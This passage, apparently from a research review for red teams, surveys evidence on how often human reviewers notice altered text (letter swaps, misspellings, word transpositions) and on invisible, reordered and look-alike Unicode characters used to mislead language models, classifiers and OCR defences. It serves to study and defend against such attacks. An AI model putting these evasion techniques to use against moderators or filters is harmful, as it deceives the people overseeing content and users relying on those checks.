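The evidence is mixed on whether swapping letters across a boundary between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, slows readers more than swapping them within a morpheme. Rayner and colleagues report from their own earlier work that "susnhine", where the swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine", slows readers more than "sunhsine", where the swap is within "shine". Man and colleagues note that studies of swaps across such boundaries have had conflicting results.

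A swap that creates another real word also makes reading harder. Someone who sees "slat" in a recipe has to reject a real word before arriving at "salt". With more scrambling, readers may not be able to tell which word the writer meant, even from context. Davis quotes a correspondent's sentence, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or shapers with points and pleats. An attacker who changes "salt" to "slat" leaves no misspelling for a reviewer to find, but the sentence may stop making sense.

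### Natural misspellings and error-filled texts

Most of these experiments used single sentences and artificial errors. In *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, Hahn, Bisk and colleagues (2019) used twenty newspaper articles averaging 323 words. They made four versions of each, with errors in 10 or 50 percent of the words. The errors were either swaps of neighbouring letters ("innocetn") or misspellings from a collection of real writers' mistakes ("inocent"). Sixteen native English speakers each read one version of every article and answered a multiple-choice question after each one.

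Readers still understood the articles, answering 72 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for other readers who saw error-free versions in an earlier experiment. A word with an error took about 24 milliseconds longer on the first pass than a correct one. Raising the error rate from 10 to 50 percent added about 7 milliseconds to every word, including the correct ones. Errors therefore slow the reading of correct words too, so the calculation above, which attributed all the extra time to the altered words, probably overstates the delay from each one.

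The difference between swaps and natural misspellings was small. Readers looked at more of the words in texts with swaps, but first-pass time differed by only 1.4 milliseconds, which could have been chance. About 36 percent of the natural misspellings spelled the word as it sounds and 17 percent dropped a letter, but 11 percent were themselves swaps or repeated letters.

Hahn and colleagues account for the pattern with *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected something is given what came before. A language model that predicts one character at a time assigns a probability $P$ to each character $x_i$. The surprisal of a word that runs from character $t$ to character $t+T$ is the sum over its characters:

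$$-\log P(x_t \ldots x_{t+T} \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) = \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} -\log P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after "innoce" the model gives n a probability of 0.99 and t a probability of 0.001. With logarithms to base 2, n would add about 0.01 to the word's surprisal and t would add about 10. "Innocetn" also contains the rare sequence "tn", while "inocent" contains only common sequences, so "innocetn" has the higher surprisal. Errors in earlier words also raise the surprisal of correct words that follow by making them harder to predict.

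The researchers trained a small neural network on newspaper text and calculated surprisal for the articles their participants had read. As the theory predicts, average surprisal was higher for words with errors than for words without them, higher for swaps than for misspellings, and higher for texts with more errors. To check that the errors themselves mattered, they repeated the calculation with every error corrected. Surprisal from the text with errors fitted the eye movements better than surprisal from the corrected text.

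A model that predicts whole words failed this test. It gave misspelled words a lower surprisal than correct ones, the opposite of the pattern in readers' eye movements. The model treated every misspelling as an unknown word, and unknown words had fairly low surprisal because 17 percent of the words in the clean articles were also outside its vocabulary.

Character surprisal might also help explain why errors at the beginning of a word slow readers so much, since an odd start makes all the following letters harder to predict. Hahn and colleagues did not test this.

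### Differences between readers and writing systems

A limit based on Durham students might not suit all reviewers, who differ in age, skill and native language. One influential theory predicts that tolerance for swapped letters grows with practice, because beginners sound out a word letter by letter and need the exact order, while experienced readers recognise the word directly from the approximate order of its letters.

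Evidence from children partly supports this. Pagan and colleagues found that the disruption lasted longer in less skilled child readers than in more skilled ones. Skill makes less difference among adults. Lee and colleagues gave 100 students and staff at Southampton many reading, spelling and memory tests and found very few links between the scores and the advantage of swapped letters over replaced ones. The participants were all competent readers with an average age of about 20, so the study is weak evidence about people who read poorly.

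Swaps can even disrupt skilled readers more than less skilled ones. In the French experiment by Mirault and colleagues, people with larger vocabularies and better spelling read normal text faster than the others but lost most of that lead on text with swaps. Man and colleagues cite another exception, expert Scrabble players, who had less extra delay from swapped non-words than ordinary students did.

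In one experiment, 54 native Chinese speakers were fastest with correct English words, slower with words whose letters were swapped, and slowest with words whose letters were replaced, which is the usual order. The differences did not clearly depend on English proficiency, though the experiment was too small to settle that. The participants' first language is written in a script without letters, so they can't have carried this pattern over from it. Native Spanish speakers with intermediate Arabic also responded faster after primes with swapped letters than after primes with replaced letters.

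Age has little effect on how readers handle swapped letters, except when they reread. Warrington and colleagues compared 20 adults aged 18 to 27 with 20 aged 65 to 76. Both groups understood the sentences, and both slowed down more for swaps at the edges of words than for swaps inside them. When readers went back over a sentence, however, swaps at the beginning of words disrupted the older group more than the younger group. In a second experiment, the computer corrected each altered word once the reader's eyes had moved past it, and this age difference disappeared. Older readers seem to recognise altered words much as younger readers do but check them more carefully afterwards.

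Mirault and colleagues also showed their sentences with the spaces between words removed. Swaps then added 306 milliseconds per sentence instead of 232, and when other participants read the sentences aloud, they pronounced the intended word for only 70 percent of the target words, compared with 94 percent with spaces. But because reading without spaces is slow even when the spelling is correct, the slowdown from swaps fell as a share of reading time, from 12 to about 10 percent. In Thai, which normally has no spaces between words, an earlier study found that swaps disrupted reading to a similar degree with and without added spaces.

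### Slower reading without noticing

None of these slowdowns shows that a reader noticed an error, because wrong letters can slow readers who are unaware of them. The clearest evidence comes from the method that Lee and colleagues used. While a participant was still looking at the word before "monkey", the screen showed "mnokey" or "mrekey" instead of "monkey". When the participant's eyes jumped forward across an invisible boundary, the computer put in the correct word. Vision blurs during such a jump, so people usually don't detect the change. The wrong letters still affect how long they look at the correct word, and replaced letters do so more than swapped ones.

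The sentence experiments can't show how often the opposite happens, when a reader spots "probelm" at once but loses almost no time. Warrington et al. and Hahn et al. told participants to expect errors, which a reviewer would not normally know to do. When Rayner's students mentioned words they had not understood, their comments were about legibility, not about which misspellings they had noticed.

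Mirault and colleagues asked their participants to rate how hard each kind of sentence had been, on a scale from 0 to 100. Normal sentences averaged 1 and sentences with swaps averaged 19. The participants evidently felt some difference, but three words in every seven contained a swap, and they were asked only at the end of the experiment. By contrast, Davis reports that people are quite often unaware of such misspellings, and Rawlinson recalled, more than twenty years later, one fast reader who noticed only four or five errors on a whole page of scrambled text.

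An attack may alter far fewer words than these experiments did. At 255 words a minute, a moderator needs about 47 seconds to read a 200-word post. By the estimate above, a single swap inside one word would add about 73 milliseconds, far too little for her to notice. She would have to see the misspelling itself to stop the post. Of the experiments described here, only the lexical decision tests asked people to catch misspellings, and those tests showed one word at a time.

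## How often readers notice errors in text

Proofreading experiments measure noticing more directly than reading times do. The experimenter plants errors in a text, asks people to mark whatever looks wrong, and counts how many of the errors they find. Adult readers catch from about a third to about nine tenths of the errors, depending on the kind of error and what they think their task is.

### Misspellings in a long passage

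Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave University of Pittsburgh students a 14-page biography of Al Gore adapted from Wikipedia. The biography contained 40 misspellings, ten repeated words ("but but") and ten missing words. Each misspelling replaced one vowel with another without changing the pronunciation, as in "conferm" for "confirm".

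Three groups read the passage with different instructions. The first looked for errors and also expected questions on the content. The second only had to find as many errors as possible. The third thought they were in a reading comprehension study, and a note at the bottom of their instruction sheet asked them to circle any typos they noticed.

| Instructions | Readers analysed | Misspellings caught | Missing words caught | Repeated words caught | False alarms per reader |
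|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and content | 71 | 83% | 52% | 48% | 2.7 |
| Errors only | 52 | 84% | 57% | 54% | 2.3 |
| Content, with a note about typos | 49 | 71% | 34% | 31% | 1.7 |

The third group comes closest to a reviewer, who reads for content and has no special reason to look for typos. But its 71 percent probably overstates the share of typos a reviewer would notice. The analysis left out another 14 people in the group who circled nothing, and counting them as having missed every typo would lower the figure to about 55 percent. Some of them may have noticed typos without circling them, but an attacker gains as much from a reviewer who ignores a typo as from one who overlooks it. Of the 49 remaining readers, 29 also said afterwards that they had doubted the stated purpose of the study, and several guessed that it was about errors.

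Readers missed more misspellings in predictable words. The first group caught 86 percent of misspellings in words that were hard to guess from the preceding text and 80 percent in words that were easy to guess. For example, 91 percent caught "systim" after "cosmos" and 87 percent caught it after "solar". The difference is small, but it means that the words before a one-letter edit can affect how noticeable it is.

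In 1983 Andrew Monk and Charles Hulme concluded from proofreading errors that readers use a word's outline, so a misspelling that changes the outline is easier to catch. Later work did not consistently confirm this. It tested verbs that can be either content words, like "have" in "they have a dog", or function words, like "have" in "they have left". In that work, readers caught more misspellings in the content words, and the position of the error within the word made no measurable difference.

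The lack of a position effect is surprising, since errors at the beginning of a word slow readers far more than errors inside it. The reason may be that someone slowed down by "rpoblem" has to work out the intended word, and the first letters are especially useful for that, while a proofreader only has to see that any letter is wrong. The kind of error could also be responsible, because the best measurements of the slowdown come from swapped letters, which readers may handle differently from other misspellings. Or there may be an effect too small for the experiment to detect. A red team therefore can't assume that an error that barely slows readers is also hard to notice.

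### Skimming, spell checking and proofreading

People move their eyes differently when they check spelling. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, asked 60 Swedish speakers to read 146-word pages in four ways: normally, thoroughly, quickly, or while looking for spelling errors. By their estimates, spell checking took about 29 percent longer than normal reading, with longer fixations and shorter jumps between them. Skimming took about 43 percent less time than normal reading, and readers skipped more words. Spell checking and skimming each lowered comprehension scores by about 0.7 points out of 5. A moderator who checked every word for odd letters would therefore take longer to read a post and understand less of it. The pages contained no misspellings, even in the spell-checking condition, so the experiment gives no detection rates.

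*Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen, 2023) measured how often readers notice errors while skimming. It gave 211 high school students in Denmark two texts of about 690 and 830 words. The students had to skim as fast as possible, underline any language errors and avoid going back. Each student saw 100 errors.

| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 71% |
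| Wrong verb form | 59% |
| Wrong grammatical gender | 55% |
| Misspelling | 33% |

The students also underlined about 12 words each that were not part of any planted error. That is 0.8 percent of the words they read, which indicates that few of them were underlining at random.

The misspellings were of kinds that Danish students often make, such as "siste" for "sidste" ("last"), which sounds the same. The researchers had found 1,099 spelling errors in 71 exam essays, but only 10 of the word-order errors. They had expected readers to pay least attention to familiar errors, and the results were consistent with this. However, the kinds of error also differed in size and position in the sentence, so the researchers did not test the differences between the rows of the table.

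Skimming may explain part of the gap between the Danish students, who caught a third of the misspellings, and the Pittsburgh students, who caught 71 percent or more. But the two groups read different languages and different kinds of misspelling, and some of the Danish students may not have known the correct spelling. If the Danish students hurried, it was probably because they were told to skim, not because of the time limit. Seven minutes for 830 words allows about 120 words a minute, less than half the Durham students' normal reading speed.

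Even when proofreading, people miss many errors that leave every word correctly spelled. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015), 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 had seven minutes to correct each 350-word passage. They corrected 76 percent of the spelling errors, 63 percent of the grammar errors and 39 percent of the errors in meaning. An error in meaning could be "moon" in place of "sun", or "smokers" and "nonsmokers" swapped.

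Most of these failures occurred because participants did not notice the error. In other passages, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, and participants got only 7 percent of the corrections wrong. They did not notice 39 percent of the unmarked errors. The older group did about as well as the younger group on spelling but noticed fewer errors in grammar and meaning. An attack that replaces one real word with another may therefore be more likely to get past an older reviewer than a younger one, but a misspelling would not be.

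### Repeated, missing and swapped words

Readers can also overlook changes to whole words. The review *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) opens with the first paragraph of *The Old Man and the Sea*, altered to repeat a "the", omit a "to" and swap "him" and "help". Huang and Staub expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of these errors.

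Adrian Staub and two colleagues measured such failures in 2019. They mixed 36 test sentences with 72 ordinary ones. They asked readers a comprehension question after each ordinary sentence and "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" after each test sentence. This design gave readers less reason to treat the task as proofreading. Huang and Staub compared the results with those of their own very similar experiments on *word transpositions*, swaps of whole words.

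| Error | Example | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 46% |
| Missing "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67% |
| Word transposition | "The boy on sat the school bus" | about 86% |
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | about 90% |

The experiments on word transpositions followed up a French experiment that Mirault and colleagues published in 2018. Participants had to decide quickly whether five-word sentences were grammatical. They wrongly accepted 12 to 16 percent of sentences like "The white was cat big", which becomes grammatical if "was" and "cat" are swapped. They accepted only about 3 percent of sentences like "The white was cat slowly", which no such swap can make grammatical.

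The French participants began each sentence with their eyes near the middle, which might have made the swaps harder to see. In *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* (Huang and Staub, 2021), readers started from the left and still missed 13 percent of the swaps. Readers missed 14 percent in a second experiment that, like the 2019 study, included comprehension questions. They also objected to 7 or 8 percent of the correct sentences, so some of the swaps they "noticed" may have been lucky guesses.

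How often readers miss errors varies widely between sentences and between people. In the first of these experiments, readers missed 24 percent of the swaps between two short content words, as in "The fragile cup red shattered into pieces", but 9 percent when one of the words was a short function word and the other was long. Many participants missed very few swaps, but a few missed a large share.

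Online readers did worse than those in the laboratory. *Readers do not strongly rely on full-context information* (Huang and Staub, 2022) reports two online experiments. Participants missed roughly 19 to 25 percent of word transpositions in the first and about 35 percent in the second, where they also missed 40 to 47 percent of omitted function words but only 12 percent of repeated words. The researchers had already excluded about half of the volunteers, mostly because their answers suggested that they were bots, not native speakers or not paying attention. The sentences differed from those used in the laboratory, so the setting may not explain the higher rates.

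### What the eyes do when a reader misses an error

The eye-tracking experiments on word transpositions mostly found that errors readers miss do not slow them down. When participants noticed a swap, they looked longer at the second of the two words, where the sentence became ungrammatical, and went back to earlier text more often. When they missed it, their eye movements on that word were about the same as in a correct sentence. Huang and Staub report the same pattern for a repeated "the".

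Readers sometimes slow down slightly even when they miss an error. In their first eye-tracking experiment, Huang and Staub found that readers who missed a swap of two words spent about 40 milliseconds longer in total on the first one than readers of the correct sentence. A missing "the" also slowed readers at the next noun, whether or not they reported the error. That comparison is not quite fair, because in the correct sentence a short, common word came before the noun.

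These results make it harder to tell from reading times whether readers noticed an error. Wrong letters can slow readers who are unaware of them, as "mnokey" did, but here readers missed errors that barely slowed them. An average slowdown of 20 milliseconds could mean that every reader slowed a little and noticed nothing, or that one reader in ten noticed the error and stopped for 200 milliseconds. An experimenter can't tell which without asking the readers.

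Readers can miss an error even when they look straight at it. Those who fixated both copies of a repeated "the" still missed the repetition a third of the time. Readers missed 11 percent of word transpositions when they had fixated both words, and 16 or 17 percent when they had skipped at least one.

Inattention explains some of the misses. In a 2012 study by Daniel Schad and colleagues, how common each word was had less effect on people's reading just before they missed an error, a sign that their minds were wandering. But those errors were gross, with words swapped across half a sentence. For subtler errors, Huang and Staub found that people read the sentence at a normal pace when they missed the error. Slower readers caught somewhat more word transpositions (a correlation of 0.34), but reading slowly doesn't ensure that people notice errors. Seventeen children aged seven and eight, who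 read very slowly and skipped few words, reported a repeated "the" in only 18 percent of cases, and they objected to correct sentences almost as often.

### Inference from noisy input

One explanation is that readers correct the text without realising it. According to *noisy-channel* theory, which Edward Gibson and colleagues developed, a reader treats the words on the page as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer meant. If $s_p$ is the sentence she perceives and $s_i$ a sentence the writer may have intended, then

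$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i)\,P(s_p \mid s_i)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely the writer was to intend that sentence. The second is how likely the intended sentence was to turn into the perceived one through a slip by the writer or a misreading.

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Suppose that a writer is 1,000 times as likely to mean that the daughter received the candle, and that writers or readers lose a "to" once in 100 such sentences. The odds are then 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1, in favour of a lost "to". "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as absurd, but the sensible reading requires someone to have added a "to" by accident. If that happens once in 10,000 sentences, the odds are 10 to 1 against the sensible reading. Consistent with this, Gibson's participants often supplied a missing "to"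 but seldom ignored an extra one.

The theory fits much of the evidence on missed errors. People often leave out "the", and a reader who sees it twice may assume her eyes landed on it twice. Neither explanation applies to "swing swing", which readers usually notice. The theory also allows for more misses when a reader skips a word, because she then has weaker evidence of what is on the page and relies more on her expectations.

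However, if readers first perceived the error and then corrected it, the correction should take time, and their eye movements usually show no delay. Huang and Staub suggest that people recognise words one at a time but don't always fit each one into the sentence immediately. If readers haven't yet fitted "on" and "sat" into the sentence, they can read them as "sat on" without first perceiving an error.

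Huang and Staub (2022) tested the first factor directly, and also found no clear evidence that readers miss more word swaps when the correct phrase is easy to predict. They compared sentences such as "Because my socks had holes, I bought a pair new", in which "new pair" is easy to predict, with less predictable versions that had "pack" in place of "pair". The share of swaps that readers missed was about 3 percentage points higher in the predictable phrases, but that difference could have been due to chance. Predictability had a clearer effect on the misspellings in the Gore biography, so it may do more to hide a wrong letter than a wrong word order.

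### Reading several words at once

Mirault and colleagues instead propose that readers miss word transpositions because they process several neighbouring words at once and are unsure of their order. Someone who reads "The white was cat big" may recognise "cat" before "was", and her knowledge of grammar then leads her to read "The white cat was big". Similar uncertainty about letter positions makes "jugde" look like "judge".

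Huang and Staub object to the parallel-reading explanation because people seem unable to recognise two words at once. When Alex White and colleagues flashed two words together, participants could identify one or the other but not both. The explanation also covers only word transpositions, since reading words in parallel would not obviously hide a missing "the".

Researchers have tried to settle whether people read words in parallel by showing the words one at a time, which makes parallel reading impossible. *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* reports three experiments in which people still accepted too many sentences with swapped words. Snell and Melo (2024), in *Do Love You Me?*, reply that the important comparison is between showing the words one at a time and showing them all together. If readers always processed words one at a time, they argue, swaps should be no harder to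 notice when the words appear together. They tested 34 Dutch students on four-word sentences and found that swaps were harder to reject than other errors only when all the words appeared together.

Most other laboratories have found some effect when words are shown one at a time. Wen and Grainger (2025), in *The transposed-word effect under serial presentation revisited*, combined the response times from such experiments and found a small but real delay, shorter than the delay when all the words are visible. People can therefore lose track of word order even when they read words one at a time, but they do so more when they see the words together. Researchers still dispute whether parallel reading causes this difference. Either way, a reviewer normally sees the whole sentence, so the higher miss rates are the relevant ones for her.

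### Rare errors, long shifts and a reader in a hurry

The texts in all of these experiments contained far more errors than a reviewer would normally expect. The Danish texts and Shafto's passages had about one error in every 15 words, and the Gore biography had one in every five or six lines. Harris and Perfetti think readers would probably have paid less attention if the errors had been further apart, but they did not test this.

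Gibson found that participants were less inclined to correct an implausible sentence to a sensible one when the experiment contained many implausible sentences. This gives some support to the idea that someone who has read only clean text should be more inclined to correct an error without noticing it. But Gibson's participants answered questions about what a sentence meant, such as whether a daughter had received something. A person can answer yes and still know that a word is missing.

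Rarity also makes people miss things in other inspection work. People who search X-ray images of luggage, for example, miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. The comparison with a moderator is loose, because she reads for content rather than searching for one kind of object. Attacks may be rare in her queue while typos are common. She could then keep noticing typos but stop suspecting that they are attacks, and a proofreading experiment would not measure that change. In carefully edited contracts, typos are rare too. A reviewer who expects none might overlook a typo introduced by an attack, or she might notice it more easily because it is unusual.

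Fatigue is even harder to judge from this evidence. Most readers took 20 to 30 minutes to read the Gore biography, the Danish session lasted about 45 minutes, and the first eye-tracking experiment on word transpositions took about 40. A moderator may read posts for a whole working day. She would probably not catch more errors in her seventh hour than these students did in their first, but we can't estimate from these experiments how many fewer she would catch.

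Rawlinson's fast reader, who noticed only four or five errors on a page of scrambled text, would be an extreme case. If most of the longer words on the page were scrambled, that reader missed nearly all the errors, whereas even the Danish students who skimmed caught a third of the misspellings. This is one researcher's distant memory of one person, so it makes it plausible that some people overlook many errors, but a red team can't base a budget on it.

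## Confusable and invisible characters

Readers can't see that a Cyrillic о has replaced a Latin one if the font draws the two identically. The errors in the proofreading experiments were all visible, so a reader who missed "conferm" could have caught it by looking again. Readers will flag a text with identical-looking substitutions exactly as often as the original, so Clara's hit rate would fall from 60 percent to 5 percent, the same as her false-alarm rate, regardless of the number of edits. The title of the paper by Boucher and colleagues contains 1,000 invisible characters and still looks ordinary.

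Not every change of this kind displays identically, though, and some confusable characters only roughly resemble the letters they replace.

### Four classes of hidden change

Boucher and colleagues sort these perturbations into four classes.

| Class | What the reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The original text | The original plus extra characters, which may split words |
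| Confusable characters | The original, or something very close to it | Different characters, often as rare or unknown tokens |
| Reorderings | The original text | The characters in another order, plus the controls that rearrange them on screen |
| Deletions | The original text, if the software carries out the deletion | The original plus the characters that vanished from the screen |

Reorderings misuse the control characters that let English share a line with Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left. In one example, the reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation names account 4321. Invisible characters can have stranger effects. After the researchers added two of them to "And I think about my father", one inside "father", a translation model produced a French sentence containing "ma masse adipeuse" (my fatty mass), apparently because it processed "fat" and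 "her" separately.

In 2021 the researchers attacked five open-source and three commercial models, using up to five perturbations per text and searching automatically for the most damaging ones. Confusable characters, reorderings and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75 percent. Invisible characters had no effect on it or on two of the other models, probably because the tokenizers discarded them. The results for particular models are now out of date.

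The experiments also show that what a budget allows depends on its unit. The researchers counted each change as one perturbation, but a reordering took ten inserted characters, a deletion two, and an invisible character one. A budget of five therefore allowed 5 to 50 extra characters, all intended to be invisible to the reader.

Boucher and colleagues' definition of imperceptibility includes differences too slight for the average reader to notice, but they did not test their changes on readers. Instead, they decided which characters were invisible by checking Unifont, a free font that covers much of Unicode, and took their confusable characters from lists that the Unicode Consortium publishes. The paper therefore offers no evidence on whether people miss a confusable character that is slightly wider or has a different curve.

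### Input cleaning and newer models

Software can strip invisible characters, put reordered text back into its displayed order and warn about deletion controls before the text reaches a model. Confusable characters are harder to handle, because someone has to decide which ordinary letter each one stands for.

Boucher and colleagues also tried a general defence that renders the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR). It stopped all their invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks on a translation model, and most of their confusable-character attacks. However, it lowered the model's score on unaltered text by 6.2 percent.

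*When Vision Fails* (2023), a later paper by Boucher and others, defeated this defence with accents and similar marks. Two marks per text were enough to push an OCR-protected toxicity classifier below 50 percent accuracy. Readers can see these marks, so the defence still forces attackers to use changes that a reviewer might catch instead of ones that no reviewer could.

Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared pass invisible characters on to the model, although a provider may remove them before the text reaches the tokenizer.

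Newer models can also often work out the original text from an altered version. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known question even with nearly all its characters altered, which made it hard for people to read. On other problems, replacing about three characters on average still induced wrong answers, because the models tended to answer the familiar textbook version. More changes did not always work better. In one problem, replacing four digits fooled ChatGPT less than replacing one. ChatGPT also remarked in one answer that some symbols seemed not to have displayed correctly, so a model may alert users to changes they have missed.

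### Displays that expose the change

Whether a character is invisible depends on the software that displays it. Boucher and colleagues point out that a font designer could give a normally invisible character a visible shape. If a font has no shape for a character, most software shows a box or a question mark, so a word containing a rare confusable character can appear as "pr□blem" on one device and "problem" on another.

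Some invisible characters are meant to change how adjacent characters look. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies the four classes to source code given to GPT models, describes one that stops two letters from joining. In English the effect is slight at most, perhaps a small gap between the f and the i of "file" in a font that normally links them. In Arabic script, where most letters join, the same character can visibly break a word.

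Deletions are the least reliable of the four classes. The 2021 paper says they work in much the same way on most platforms. But *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, a summary on the project's website, says they display as intended only in some settings, such as text printed by a Python program. A moderator reading posts in a web browser might see the extra characters.

Invisible and confusable characters are much more robust. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both survived transmission over SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard, and looked the same on Android and iOS. People who receive spam by phone therefore can't rely on the display to reveal these characters.

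When a user copies text, most systems leave out deleted characters, so a reviewer who pastes the text into a chatbot submits a version without them. Invisible and confusable characters are usually copied too, and the homework study depends on this.

Searching text can expose changes that readers can't see. In 2021 a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while a query that looked identical but contained 250 invisible characters returned none. A moderator who searches a post for "problem" may get no match for a word she can see on her screen. Some code editors also highlight invisible and confusable characters. A red team that claims its changes display identically should therefore compare screenshots from the software its reviewers use, and find out whether the reviewers search or copy the text.

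### Unicode's test for look-alike strings

The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of similar characters for security purposes. The shorter one contains characters that are meant to look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic o. The longer one, called *confusables*, also includes characters that look slightly different but that people are likely to mix up.

The longer list assigns each confusable character a *prototype*, a character or short sequence that stands for its whole group. The prototype of the Cyrillic о is the Latin o. Capital I and the digit 1 share the prototype l, and the prototype of m is the pair rn. To compare two strings, software converts each into a *skeleton*. It separates accents from their letters, drops characters that normally display nothing, and replaces every remaining character with its prototype. For text that mixes writing directions, the current standard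 also takes the displayed order into account. The strings $X$ and $Y$ count as confusable if

$$\text{skeleton}(X) = \text{skeleton}(Y)$$

Skeletons are only for comparison, and nobody is meant to read them.

| Strings compared | Skeletons | Confusable? |
|---|---|---|
| "paypal", and the same with a Cyrillic а | paypal, paypal | Yes |
| "paypal" and "paypaI" with a capital I | paypal, paypal | Yes |
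| "modem" and "modern" | rnodern, rnodern | Yes |
| "blogspot" and "bl0gspot" | blogspot, blOgspot | No |
| "facebook" and "facébook" | facebook, facébook | No |

The fourth pair does not match because the prototype of zero is capital O. The fifth does not match because the accent stays in the skeleton, so the test would also miss the accents that defeated the OCR defence.

The test also depends on how complete the list is. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, built a second list by comparing images of characters in the Unifont font. Among the characters permitted in web addresses, Unicode's list had 627 look-alike pairs and theirs had 13,208, but only 127 pairs were on both. Part of the mismatch comes from the font, since Unifont lacks many of the permitted characters and another font would produce other pairs. Most of the pairs missing from Unicode's list involve characters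 that an English text would not contain, but they include 316 look-alikes for basic Latin characters. Suzuki and colleagues also evaluated the lists with people and report that their own pairs were more confusing.

The skeleton test is harder to use on ordinary text because it needs a second string for comparison. A browser can compare a new address with those of well-known sites, but a moderator's software doesn't have the original version of an altered post. It could compare each word with a dictionary, but it would then have to accept "modern" as a real word and not treat it as a disguised "modem". Checking for words that mix alphabets is simpler. This would catch a lone Cyrillic letter in "problem" but miss "paypaI", which is entirely Latin.

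### People shown look-alike addresses

Web addresses provide the best evidence on whether people notice confusable characters, because fraudsters have used such characters in addresses since at least 2000, when someone set up paypaI.com, with a capital "I" in place of the "l", to collect PayPal passwords. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, tries to display legitimate international addresses normally while protecting users from look-alikes. When an address mixes certain alphabets, Chrome and Firefox show it in a coded form that begins with "xn--" and looks nothing like the imitated address.

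*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) tested five major browsers and two mobile ones with more than 9,000 cases and found weaknesses in all of them. In its user study, the look-alike addresses that got past the browsers' defenses were still highly deceptive.

Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, asked 2,067 internet users in Japan whether each of eighteen addresses was safe. Eleven were imitations, and seven were genuine but often unfamiliar, such as amazonaws.com. The researchers scored how closely a picture of each address matched a picture of the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

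| Addresses | Number | Participants who could recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitations with similarity below 0.999 | 7 | 16.60% |
| Imitations with similarity of 0.999 or more | 4 | 0.19% |
| Genuine addresses | 7 | 13.95% |

These are percentages of people, not of addresses, so they can't be compared with the detection rates from proofreading. The first two rows can still be compared with each other, because the same people judged both groups. Anyone who distrusted every address would have recognised both kinds of imitation, but at most about four people (0.19 percent of 2,067) did so. Most of those who recognised the less similar imitations must therefore have reacted to something they saw.

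Suspicion also played a part. Participants who knew more about computer security were better at recognising imitation addresses but no better at recognising genuine ones. This would happen if their knowledge made them readier to call any address unsafe.

Asking participants whether an address is safe measures their suspicion more directly than whether they noticed an altered character. A participant could see the accent in "wikipédia.org" and take it for a French version of the site, or could distrust sex.com because of its subject, which is why the researchers included that genuine address. The setting also made detection unusually easy, because participants judged one short string at a time and knew that some might be unsafe, whereas a moderator reading a 200-word post does not inspect each letter.

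The similarity scores are a poor guide to what people can see. "Paypâl.com" scored 0.993 because the circumflex changes few pixels. A minimum score of 0.99 would allow this change, even though any attentive reader can see it. The misspelled "faeceb0ok.com" scored 0.845, and the genuine google.com.vn scored 0.950 against google.com.

Confusable characters thus form a scale, and only part of it has evidence on noticing or suspicion.

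| Resemblance | Example | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape in the reader's font | "problem" with a Cyrillic о | Almost nobody recognised imitation addresses of this kind |
| Slightly different shape or width | "paypaI" with a capital I, in many fonts | Little, and it would hold only for the font tested |
| Same letter with an added mark | "paypâl" | A minority recognised a group of addresses made up mostly of this kind |
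| Another symbol that suggests the letter | "Mex!(0" for "Mexico" | Mainly tests of legibility |

### Readable text that nobody would overlook

Several studies of the lower half of this scale asked whether people could read the altered text. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER, an attack that replaces characters at random with visually similar ones. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, commenters hardly ever used VIPER's accented letters. Six university staff and students read sentences altered by VIPER and typed what they thought the originals were. Even when VIPER replaced 80 percent of the characters, they recovered at least 93 percent of them.

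Simple accents did not measurably reduce copying accuracy. Participants copied 75 percent of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5 percent of the unaltered ones. One accented sentence began "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř", which is easy to read, but a reviewer would notice the accents.

*When Vision Fails* reached a similar result with 194 online participants and lighter changes to the text. Between 93 and 98 percent retyped the example sentences correctly. Between 80 and 99.5 percent gave each of twelve comments the correct label, toxic or not. Although the advertisement for the survey did not mention accents, the instructions asked participants to retype the sentences without any, so the results do not show how many people would have noticed the accents unprompted.

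Seth, Stureborg and colleagues studied legibility on a much larger scale in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023). Their data set, LEGIT, contains 30,320 judgements by 150 online workers. The researchers took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some letters with visually similar characters, drawn from 12,287 candidates in more than 100 scripts. For each judgement, a worker saw two altered versions of a word without the original and chose the more legible one, or answered that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. When three workers judged the same pair, all three agreed in 49 percent of cases and at least two agreed in 93 percent.

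The researchers then trained a model to predict legibility from a picture of the altered word beside the original. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of words the model called legible that really were, with recall $R$, the share of legible words that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

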